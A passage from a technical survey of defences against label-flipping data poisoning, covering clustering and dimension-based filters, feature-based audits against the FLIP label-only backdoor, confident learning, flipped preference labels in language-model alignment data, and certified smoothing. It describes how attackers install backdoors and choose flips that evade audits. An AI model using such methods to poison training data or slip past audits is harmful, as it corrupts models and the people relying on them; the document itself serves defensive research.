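DBSCAN with radius δ returns exactly the clean examples as its largest cluster if every poisoned example lies more than δ from the clean region of its labelled class, the region's edge is smooth enough, and the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones. When there is a clear gap between classes, examples with flipped labels meet the distance condition because they lie on the other side of the gap. Even a compact group of them would form a separate cluster and be removed, whereas nearest-neighbour relabelling leaves such a group in place.

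The requirement still grows exponentially with ρ. With X = 10 and minPts = 5, and ignoring constants, the first expression alone limits ρ to about four for a data set of 60,000 examples, and the second is stricter. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is probably too conservative, because it requires the filter to remove every poisoned example.

The other conditions are more worrying in practice. Where classes overlap, some flipped examples lie inside the region of their new class. An attacker could also start at a narrow gap and flip a chain of examples, each within δ of the next, to connect the poisoned group to the main cluster. And a real class may consist of several separate groups, such as sevens written with and without a crossbar, so the filter would discard all but the largest.

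### How the filters compared

Ding and colleagues compared the DBSCAN filter with four of Koh and colleagues' filters and a robust SVM, and found that the DBSCAN filter was the most stable as the share of poisoned data increased. Their finding that intrinsic dimension matters more than the number of coordinates comes from artificial data. They generated each class from random polynomials and used the polynomial's degree, varied from 25 to 65, as a rough stand-in for the doubling dimension.

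On three real data sets, they used ALFA's label flips and an attack from Koh and colleagues. Accuracies under ALFA ranged from roughly 84% to 100%, and the DBSCAN filter generally did best. The F1 scores in the table measure how well each filter identified the poisoned examples when ALFA flipped 10% of the labels. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of its removals that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

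| Data set | Examples | Coordinates | DBSCAN | Sphere | Slab | Training loss | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1,520 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.60 | below 0.1 | 0.59 | below 0.1 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 112 | 0.86 | 0.40 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Satimage | 2,236 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.98 | below 0.1 | 0.41 | below 0.1 |

The nearest-neighbour filter could be expected to fail because its score doesn't use the labels. The slab filter's failure is surprising, since it should work well in the Gaussian example. It may fail because the spread of real classes along the line between their centroids is larger than the distance between the centroids, but the paper doesn't examine this.

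These tests favoured the DBSCAN filter. Its radius is tuned until the largest cluster has the right number of clean examples, which requires knowing how many examples the attacker poisoned, and neither attack was designed to account for DBSCAN. The real data sets have at most 112 coordinates, so the evidence on high dimension comes from the artificial data.

Ding and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and report no running times. For Mushrooms, comparing all pairs takes at most 7.4 × 10⁹ multiplications, which would take less than a tenth of a second on the slow machine from the earlier examples. Tuning the radius means running DBSCAN repeatedly, but every run can use the same computed distances.

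### Weighting examples by local intrinsic dimension

Doubling dimension is a single number for a whole data set, but intrinsic dimension can also vary from point to point. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) uses this variation to find suspicious examples. Its method, K-LID-SVM, keeps every example but gives suspicious ones less weight in training. A journal version followed in 2021.

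Let F(s) be the share of the data within distance s of a point. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at that distance is s · F′(s) / F(s), the relative rate at which neighbours accumulate as the distance grows. For points spread evenly over a plane, F grows as s², and the formula gives 2. To estimate the LID from the distances s₁, …, s_k to a point's k nearest neighbours, take

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(sᵢ / s_max) ],

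where s_max is the largest of these distances.

This formula doesn't use labels, so Weerasinghe and colleagues compute it twice for each example, once among examples with the same label and once among those with the other label. They then divide the first value by the second.

Suppose k = 4. A point's nearest neighbours from its true class lie at distances 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, and those from the other class at 10, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.5. The logarithms average −0.303 for the first group, which gives an LID of 3.3, and −0.0218 for the second, which gives 45.8. The distant group has the higher LID because a small relative increase in distance takes in all of its members. With the correct label, the ratio is 3.3 / 45.8 = 0.07. If the attacker flips the label, the two groups swap roles and the ratio becomes 13.9.

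The published method replaces each distance s with exp(γs²) − 1, which comes from the RBF kernel. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe this as measuring LID in a space where the classes are better separated. The new distance increases with the old one, so every example keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order, and only the spacing changes. The spacing still mattered in their tests, where the version with ordinary distances could do worse than no defence on the Acoustic data set.

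To turn ratios into weights, the defender needs to know how the ratios are distributed among clean examples and among flipped ones. The method divides the clean density by the flipped density and fits a smooth curve to the result, which gives each example a weight between 0.1 and 1. This weight multiplies the SVM's penalty for misclassifying the example.

The weak point is how the algorithm gets the two distributions. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that a defender could obtain them by simulating an attack or asking an expert to check a sample. In the experiments, however, the algorithm took them from the flipped and unflipped examples, and also used them to choose γ. A real defender wouldn't know which labels were flipped, and the competing defences weren't given this information.

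### Results and cost of the weighting defence

The tests used six data sets with 364 to 1,500 training examples each. One of them, OMNeT, comes from a simulated radio network in which the classifier is trained to detect malicious transmitters. Weerasinghe and colleagues compared K-LID-SVM with the kernel correction of 2011 and with the least-squares SVM, which spreads influence over all examples. The table gives test error in per cent under ALFA, averaged over flip rates from 0% to 30%.

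| Data set | No defence | K-LID-SVM | Least-squares SVM | Kernel correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.3 | 8.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Acoustic | 39.9 | 36.9 | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Ijcnn1 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 35.1 |
| Seismic | 30.9 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 33.4 |
| Splice | 29.9 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 34.6 |
| OMNeT | 41.2 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 33.4 |

K-LID-SVM reduced the average error from 27.4% to 23.7% across all five ways of choosing which labels to flip and all six data sets. It never did worse than no defence, but the gain was often small for a method that used information about which labels were wrong. The least-squares SVM did not use this information and clearly beat K-LID-SVM on two data sets. The kernel correction mostly increased the error.

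When 30% of labels were flipped, the weighting defence lost much of its effect. At that rate, flipped examples have other flipped examples among their neighbours, so the two distributions overlap and nearly every example gets the same low weight. A compact group of flipped labels should cause the same problem at a much lower overall flip rate, as it does for nearest-neighbour relabelling.

The method could also struggle with data that are truly high-dimensional. LID depends only on ratios of distances, so it doesn't change if all the distances from a point grow by the same factor. In the Gaussian example, distances between classes are slightly longer than distances within them, but their spread relative to their size is almost the same. By a rough calculation for the nearest fifth of each class, the LID within a class is only about 3% below the LID between classes. With ten neighbours, the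 random error of the estimate is about 30%, far larger than that difference. The kernel version does little better. A nearest-neighbour vote would make better use of the same distances.

Computation is a minor obstacle. Weerasinghe and colleagues estimate LID within random batches of 100 examples. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this takes 4.7 × 10⁹ multiplications, or about 0.05 seconds on the slow machine, although the searches for k and γ add to this. They noticed no significant differences in running time between the defences. Small batches make the estimates less reliable. This may partly explain why accuracy dropped by about 3% on average when they split the radio data among five listening stations, each computing its own estimates.

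The experiments used small training sets because, as with nearest-neighbour relabelling, the attacks were too slow for larger ones. On large datasets, training the SVM would be the harder step, since an RBF kernel reintroduces the n by n matrix that batching avoids.

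## Searching for wrong labels in learned features

The dog and fish photographs in Steinhardt and colleagues' tests were hard to attack largely because a trained network had already converted them into features that separate the classes. Label filters and relabelling rules can also use such features, called embeddings, instead of raw pixels or word counts. Embeddings are usually shorter than the raw inputs and can make an example's nearest neighbours much more likely to belong to its true class.

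A defender can get embeddings from a network trained without labels, such as one that learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Label poisoning can't affect these features. The defender can instead use a classifier trained on the suspect data set. Its features suit the task, but training may have moved the mislabelled examples towards the class the attacker gave them, which would hide them from any check that compares neighbours.

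### A backdoor made only of labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared the two kinds of features in a defence against FLIP, the attack that installs a backdoor by changing only labels. FLIP has three steps:

1. Train "expert" models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, trigger included. Record how the models' parameters change during training.
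2. Search for a set of soft labels, with one number per class for each clean image, that makes a model trained on the clean images follow the same path.
3. Relabel the images for which a wrong class beats the correct one by the largest margin.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and the attacker changed 1,500 labels (3%). In one attack, the attacker wanted trucks containing the trigger to be classified as deer. The resulting ResNet-32 classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%. The defender had the images and their given labels, but no trusted labels and no sign that an attack had taken place.

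### The same checks on four sets of features

Dey and Islam kept the labels and the checks fixed and changed only the features. One check scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. Another averages the features of each labelled class to get a prototype, and scores each image by

(highest similarity to any prototype) − (similarity to the prototype of its given label).

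To reduce the influence of flipped labels, the prototype check first drops the 20% of each class that lie farthest from a provisional average.

The table shows how well each check ranked the flipped labels above the correct ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.03 here. DINOv2 is a public image encoder trained without labels.

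| Features | Dimensions | Neighbours, truck→deer | Neighbours, dog→cat | Prototypes, truck→deer | Prototypes, dog→cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 64 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 384 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 768 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 64 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On dog→cat, the features learned from poisoned labels were almost useless. The same network trained on correct labels gave nearly perfect features, so the poisoned labels caused the failure, not supervised training itself. The correct-label row is only a control, because a defender with correct labels wouldn't need an audit. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the results either, since the worst features have the fewest dimensions and the larger DINOv2 embedding did better than the smaller one.

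Whether neighbours belong to the same class matters more. With correct labels, a nearest-neighbour vote on DINOv2 features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the encoder was trained on web images much like these, and that its neighbours may be less reliable for medical scans or satellite pictures. Embeddings do not guarantee good results in other fields either, as Curie barely helped on film reviews represented as embeddings.

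Features learned without labels help only those checks that compare an example with its given label. Activation clustering, an older backdoor defence, splits the examples in each labelled class into two groups by their features and looks for the poison in one of the groups. It worked fairly well within the target class on the poisoned network's features, because that network had learned the backdoor. It failed on dog→cat with DINOv2 features, because relabelling a dog doesn't change its picture.

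### How training hides a wrong label

Accidental errors distort a model's features too. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned image models on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 39% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, a vote among each image's ten neighbours in one model's features disagreed with 45% of the labels. After 40 passes, it disagreed with only 9%. By then the model had learned to predict nearly all the wrong labels.

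Li and colleagues found that the model's gradients still contain useful information at this stage. The gradient of an example's loss shows how training would change each parameter to fit its label better. If p is the probability the model gives to the label, then

gradient = −(1 − p) · v,

where v is the gradient of the difference between the model's output for that label and a weighted average of its outputs for the other classes. As the model fits the label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels the factor 1 − p and leaves a pattern that depends only on v.

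The audit compares the absolute values in this pattern with the average pattern of each class. It then relabels the example as the closest other class, recomputes the pattern and flags the example if the new label fits better. On the 39% set, the audit separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.758 for the neighbours' vote. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

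The method needs only the trained model and its training data, and it checks 5,000 images in 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics card. Li and colleagues tested it on human and random labelling errors, but not on labels flipped by an attacker.

### What retraining added to the ranking

Because a good ranking doesn't guarantee a safe model, Dey and Islam deleted the most suspicious images, retrained the network and measured how often the backdoor still worked. Each audit used the small DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images, 2,981 for truck→deer and 2,728 for dog→cat. These were the numbers of images whose labels differed from those of most of their neighbours, so the defender didn't need to know how many labels the attacker had changed. Confident learning, the third audit in the table, uses predicted probabilities.

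| Audit | AUROC, dog→cat | AUPRC, dog→cat | Attack success, dog→cat | Attack success, truck→deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% | 0.2% |

On dog→cat, the prototype check had the lowest AUROC but gave by far the safest model. AUROC covers the whole ranking, whereas a defender deletes only the top few per cent. AUPRC gives more weight to the top, but it doesn't fully predict the outcome either, since confident learning and the neighbour check had nearly the same AUPRC but left different amounts of the attack in place. Even a network trained on correct labels classifies about 6% of triggered dogs as cats, so 25.7% is somewhat closer to a successful defence than it looks.

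Dey and Islam also tested SPECTRE, a defence that FLIP's developers recommend. It searches for poisoned examples in the features of a model trained on the poisoned data. SPECTRE reduced the truck attack's success rate to 1.0%, but it deleted 10,000 images, and the retrained model was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the one trained after the prototype check. On dog→cat, deleting the same number of images still left the attack with a 51.3% success rate.

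The audits removed flipped examples but never relabelled them. It therefore remains open whether nearest-neighbour relabelling would do as well with these features.

### An attacker who avoids suspicious flips

Some flipped labels are hard to detect even with good features. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted the images of one class that could be given the other's label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. They found 265 dog images that could be labelled "cat" in this way, but no truck images that could be labelled "deer". The prototype check removed the truck attack completely. On the three pairs where such images existed, the attack still succeeded on about a quarter of triggered images. Only one of the four pairs had a count of zero, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

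An adaptive attacker can use only flips with low suspicion scores. On dog→cat, when the attacker targeted the prototype check, that check found only 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour check found 58.5% of them. The neighbour check was also harder to evade, as the attacker could place only five flips against it, compared with 579 against the prototype check under the same limit on suspicion.

In a further test, the defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of the images. The adaptive attacks still succeeded on 14% to 24% of triggered dogs, only four or five points less than without deletion. Finding more flips hardly helped. One check found 45% of them and the other 28%, but the retrained models differed by only about two points. The adaptive attacks were far weaker than the original, however, which had succeeded 94.7% of the time, so the audit may help here mainly by forcing the attacker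 to give up the most effective flips. A stronger attacker could also redesign the flips around the audit, but Dey and Islam did not test this.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced in *Confident Learning*, estimates how many examples of each true class have each given label. It starts from predicted probabilities for every example, computed by a model that did not train on that example. The usual way to get these is to split the data into four parts and train four models, each on three of the parts. The method then takes four steps:

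1. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
2. Count an example as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out.
3. Arrange the counts in a table of given labels against estimated true labels.
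4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that given label.

Suppose a data set contains five images labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog". With two classes, the probability of the other class is 1 minus the value shown.

| Given label | Probability of the given label | Threshold | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.66 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
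| Dog | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The last "cat" has a 0.9 probability of being a dog, which exceeds the dog threshold, so the method flags its label. The "cat" row counts only four of the five images labelled "cat", so scaling turns its counts of 3 and 1 into 3.75 and 1.25. The estimated share of wrong labels is 1.25 out of 10, or 12.5%.

The thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method flags every wrong label and no correct ones, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. If 10% of dogs are labelled "cat", for example, every dog must have been equally likely to get that label.

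A deliberate attacker can choose which dogs to relabel. Suppose 10% of the dogs are spaniels, and the attacker labels every spaniel as a cat. The overall error rate for dogs is the same as before, but the models now confidently predict "cat" for the spaniels they didn't train on, so confident learning doesn't flag the wrong labels. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every part contains the same error.

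### How confident learning performs

Early results were strong for random errors. When Northcutt and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random wrong labels, with some confusions more likely than others, an ordinary network reached about 60% accuracy. Removing the flagged examples before training raised this to about 87%. They also applied the method to ImageNet and about ten million Amazon reviews, which both contain naturally occurring errors. In a manual check of 500 flagged ImageNet images, 58% had a wrong label or another problem, such as several objects in the picture or overlapping classes.

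In more recent tests, the share of wrong labels missed depended on the pattern of errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let each method flag as many labels as were wrong. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other classes, four versions of confident learning missed 9% to 24% of the wrong labels. When all the errors in a class went to one other class, the same versions missed 23% to 33%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they missed 14% to 40% and 38% to 63%, respectively.

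A simpler method did better in all these cases. It averages the model's predictions over training and compares the probability of the given label with that of the most likely alternative. It missed 6% to 7% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 18% on CIFAR-100, and needed one training run instead of several. On Clothing1M, a set of more than a million clothing photographs with about 38% wrong labels, it missed 28% of the errors, compared with 33% to 42% for confident learning.

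Real errors can be even harder to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared confident learning with a full human review of 40,000 scanned documents. The review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Depending on the model that supplied the probabilities, confident learning put the share at 2.0% to 6.0% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the problem labels. It found the fewest when it used the most accurate of the 11 models. A likely reason is that the models had trained on other pages with the same kinds of errors and learned to repeat them, much as in the spaniel example.

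### The largest tests, and the cost of larger ones

The largest test of a learned-feature audit against deliberate label changes appears to be Dey and Islam's, which used 50,000 images in ten classes. Taheri and colleagues trained on more examples (about 71,000 Android apps), but their defences used the apps' recorded features directly. The tests on millions of examples all involve accidental errors, so they show that the audits can run at that size but not that they would stop an attacker.

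Computation is unlikely to be what prevents larger tests. Dey and Islam's measurements for 50,000 images were:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Computing the small DINOv2 features | 278 seconds |
| Finding 20 neighbours for every image | 36 seconds |
| Prototype check | 0.09 seconds |
| Training the network once | 3,372 seconds |

The prototype audit, including the final retraining, takes 1.08 times as long as training the network once. SPECTRE takes about twice as long as one training run, because it first needs a model trained on the poisoned data. At the same speed per image, computing features for ImageNet's 1.28 million images would take about two hours.

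The prototype check compares each example with K class averages, which takes about n · K · m multiplications for embeddings of m numbers. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 768 numbers per image, that is about 10¹² multiplications, or ten seconds on the slow machine from the earlier examples. Confident learning needs about n · K + K² operations once it has the predicted probabilities, so training the extra models accounts for almost all of its computation.

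A neighbour check needs more computation because the number of comparisons grows as n², even when the check runs in blocks. Approximate neighbour search reduces this number. One common version groups the embeddings into about √n cells, each with a centre. For each example, it finds the few closest centres and searches only their cells. If it searches ten cells of average size per example, the total is about 11 · n^1.5 · m multiplications.

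| Examples (768 numbers each) | All pairs, in blocks | Approximate search | Time on an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 13 seconds or 0.1 seconds |
| 1 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 89 days or 45 minutes |

These times cover only the search arithmetic, not building the cells or moving the data. A billion examples would require the approximate version.

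The approximate search sometimes misses a true neighbour and returns one slightly farther away. This has little effect on a vote, because one wrong neighbour out of 20 changes the share that disagree with the label by at most 0.05. An audit can therefore tolerate more search errors than an application that needs the single closest match.

### Preference labels for language models

Developers also train language models on preference labels. Each label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator preferred. An attacker can flip a label by marking the worse response as better.

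*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four data sets. One method removes a pair if most of six public reward models, which score the quality of responses, disagree with its label. Another trains reward models on the suspicious data itself and removes the pairs whose labels fit those models worst. The method using public models gave better results on all four data sets, measured by the average score a separate reward model gave the final language model's responses. This resembles the advantage of label-free image features, although the separate reward model may share some of the public models' preferences.

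Relabelling pairs was riskier than removing them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning. Removing the pairs that the public models voted against raised it to 8.5, but reversing the labels of those pairs lowered it to 3.2.

The disagreements and mistakes in these data sets are natural, and there is no record of which labels are wrong, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a detection rate for deliberate flips. The direct evidence is limited and discouraging. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which existing defences gave little protection against flipped preference labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead changes the training method to tolerate a limited number of flips, without trying to find them first.

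## Certified predictions by randomised label smoothing

Dey and Islam's adaptive attacker kept part of the backdoor working by choosing label flips that looked ordinary. A pointwise certificate holds whichever r labels the attacker changed, so the defender doesn't have to find the flips.

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) describe their method, randomised label smoothing, as the first to certify individual predictions against any type of data poisoning. It flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this with fresh flips and takes a majority vote of the classifiers. The random flips partly hide any change an attacker has made, so a few changed labels can shift the vote only slightly.

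### Two methods called label smoothing

Bal and colleagues call this method "label smoothing", but the term usually refers to soft-target label smoothing, which trains a single model on softened labels, such as 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. That technique doesn't involve a vote or provide a guarantee.

Soft targets help somewhat against random errors. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, replaced 20% of ImageNet's training labels with random ones. Label smoothing raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, while a method that corrects for the assumed noise reached 73.4%. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found that the benefit disappears when many labels are wrong. For two classes with the same flip rate e, they prove that if a smoothing rate s works best on clean labels, the best rate on noisy ones is (s − 2e)/(1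 − 2e). With s = 0.1 and e = 20%, this is −0.5, so the targets become 1.25 and −0.25, which pushes the model to be more confident. Both papers study random errors, not deliberate attacks.

### From a vote to a certificate

Suppose there are two classes. Let Y be the n training labels and Y′ another set of labels that differs from Y in r places. Random flipping turns each set into a probability distribution over all 2ⁿ possible label sets. Let p be the winning class's share of the vote when the flips start from Y. The certificate follows from comparing two quantities.

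The first is the distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger when samples make it easier to tell two distributions apart. Where Y and Y′ agree, the divergence is zero. Where they differ, a label has probability 1 − q under one distribution and q under the other, which contributes (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). The flips are independent, so the contributions add up to

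r (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

The second quantity is the divergence needed to change the winner. Training a classifier and recording its vote can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart. The winner's share can therefore fall from p to one half only if the divergence is at least that between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

As long as the first quantity is no larger than the second, the winner stays the same. The method therefore certifies every r up to

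r = −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)], rounded down.

For p = 0.99, the numerator is 3.23. At q = 0.1 the denominator is 3.52, so even a 99% majority certifies no flips. At q = 0.4 the denominator is 0.162, and the same majority certifies 19 flips.

| q | Flips certified at p = 0.99 | Losing share needed to certify 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | about 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| 0.3 | 4 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
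| 0.4 | 19 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.45 | 80 | 0.5% |
| 0.475 | 322 | 10% |

More noise makes each flip cheaper to certify, but it also makes the individual classifiers worse, so a 99% majority becomes harder to reach.

With K classes, a flipped label changes to one of the other K − 1 at random, and the denominator becomes 2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) ln((1 − q)(K − 1)/q). At q = 0.1, the denominator is 7.8 for ten classes and 16.4 for a thousand. The same vote share therefore certifies fewer than half as many flips with ten classes as it does with two.

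The defender can apply the formula to labels that may already be poisoned. If the attacker changed no more than r of them, the prediction is the same as it would have been with the original labels, though it may still be wrong. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, suggests the method for decisions about loans or parole, where it matters that nobody could have forced a particular outcome by tampering with the data.

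### Why sampling isn't enough

Researchers first used smoothing to protect classifiers from small changes to a test image. In that setting, the defender estimates p by classifying thousands of noisy copies of the image. When the noise is in the labels, the defender must train a new classifier for each noisy copy of the training labels. Dey and Islam's network took almost an hour to train, so training 10,000 such networks one after another would take more than a year.

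Even 10,000 classifiers would certify a prediction against only a few flips. If all of them voted for the same class, the defender could say with 99.9% confidence that the losing share is below 0.07%, which certifies 36 flips at q = 0.4 and one flip at q = 0.1. Certifying 100 flips at q = 0.4 would take about 300 million unanimous classifiers. At q = 0.1, it would require establishing a losing share of 10⁻¹⁵³, which no feasible number of classifiers could do.

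### A prediction that is linear in the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the classifier. They first convert every input into an embedding of m numbers, using a method that doesn't depend on the suspect labels, and then fit a linear model to the labels by least squares. Let X be the n by m table of training embeddings, y the labels coded as 0 and 1, and h the embedding of a test input. The model's score for that input is

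αᵀy, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h.

The model predicts class 1 if the score is at least ½. The number λ sets the strength of the regularisation, which keeps the model's coefficients small.

The list α contains one weight per training example and doesn't depend on the labels, so the defender computes it only once. "Retraining" on a new set of labels then only requires adding up the weights of the examples labelled 1.

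When the labels flip at random, the score is a sum of n independent terms, and a Chernoff bound limits the probability that it lands on the wrong side of ½. For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(½ − αᵀy)) is at least 1 whenever the score is ½ or less, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability of a score that low:

P(αᵀy ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) · Π E[exp(−tαᵢyᵢ)].

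The average splits into a product because the flips are independent. The algorithm uses Newton's method, a standard iterative search, to find the t that gives the smallest bound, then puts that bound into the formula for r as the losing share. The certificate holds with certainty, whereas one based on sampling holds only with high probability.

### How loose the certificate is

A small example shows how much robustness the certificate misses. Suppose 100 training examples have identical features, with 90 labelled 1 and 10 labelled 0. Without regularisation, every weight is 1/100 and least squares predicts the majority label. An attacker who flips 40 labels produces a tie, which still counts as class 1, so the unsmoothed classifier withstands exactly 40 flips. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions, it withstands 4,000. The table shows how many flips the smoothed version certifies.

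| q | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 802 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,036 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 1,365 |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 1,664 |

The certificate covers well under half of the label flips that the classifier can withstand, but it does not get worse as the training set grows. At q = 0.1, it covers flips of 9% of the labels with 100 training examples and 10.4% with 10,000. At q = 0.4, the share rises from 1% to 8%.

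Small values of q give better certificates here. When q is tiny, the vote is wrong only if the random flips include about 40 harmful ones. The probability of this is roughly q⁴⁰, ignoring the number of ways it can happen. Each additional certified flip requires that probability to be smaller by a factor of about q², so the certificate approaches 20 flips, half the true number, as q approaches zero.

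Much of this gap comes from the KL divergence, which reduces the difference between two distributions to a single number. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a tighter bound, calculated by working out which label sets could make up the losing vote in the worst case. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.4, it certifies 33 flips, while the simple formula certifies 19. They found that it certified about twice as many flips overall at q = 0.4.

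The tighter bound, from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), can be slow to compute. For n labels, the paper's algorithm takes on the order of n³ steps for each value of r. With 60,000 labels, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 36 minutes on the slow machine from the earlier examples. The defender can reuse the results for every test input, but would have to repeat the calculation for hundreds of values of r.

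For two classes, the ratio between the probabilities of a label set under the two distributions depends only on the r places where Y and Y′ differ, so the calculation can ignore the other n − r labels. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) presents a certificate whose computational complexity doesn't depend on the size of the input or the number of categories.

Very small values of q cause a separate problem with numerical precision. To certify 23 flips at q = 0.0001, the losing share must be about 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but ordinary floating-point numbers can't distinguish p from 1 once the losing share falls below about 10⁻¹⁶. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a high-precision arithmetic library, which became too slow for q below 0.0001. Much of this problem also looks avoidable, because the formula needs only the logarithm of the losing share, which the Chernoff bound can provide directly.

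### Time and memory

The defender sets up and solves one system of m equations, which takes about n · m² + m³ operations and never requires an n by n table. For each test input, computing α takes about n · m multiplications, and each step of Newton's method passes through the n labels once.

Rosenfeld and colleagues report that, for most of their data sets, certifying an input took no noticeably longer than classifying it with a neural network. CIFAR-10 required more computation because it has ten classes, and the algorithm computes a separate bound for every pair of classes. These computations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

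For ImageNet, with 1.28 million examples and 768 numbers per embedding, the slow machine would take about eight seconds for the main matrix product and a hundredth of a second per test image for α. Newton's method would take longer. If the defender compares only the highest-scoring class with its 999 rivals, ten steps per rival involve about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ terms. These would take a tenth of a second if each term took as long as a multiplication, and perhaps ten times longer in practice because the terms contain exponentials. Comparing all 499,500 pairs would take 500 times as long. The embeddings fill about 4 GB of memory. In time and memory, then, the method does scale to large data sets, contrary to Bal and colleagues' objection.

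The number of raw input coordinates, d, affects only the computation of the embeddings. The embedding dimension, m, matters more because it also affects how much the method can certify. The random flips give the score a variance of q(1 − q)Σαᵢ², and in least squares without regularisation, Σαᵢ² averages m/n over the training examples. Extra features therefore make the vote noisier unless they also separate the classes better. Raw images would do badly because they have many features that separate the classes poorly.

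### Results on the digits 1 and 7

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured certified accuracy at r flips, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and certifies against r flipped training labels. This measure lets the attacker choose a different set of r flips for each test example. An attacker who must use one poisoned training set for all test examples could do no more damage.

The experiment on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 used 13,007 training images and 50 features from a small network trained on the other eight digits. Without an attack, the smoothed classifier reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for four noise levels, next to the undefended network's accuracy under the attacks tested.

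| Flips | Share of labels | Undefended, attacked | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.0 | 94.0 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 91.6 | 89.2 | 82.5 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| 500 | 3.8% | 46.7 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 15.0 | 57.3 | 62.8 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.7 | 40.9 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 63.8 |

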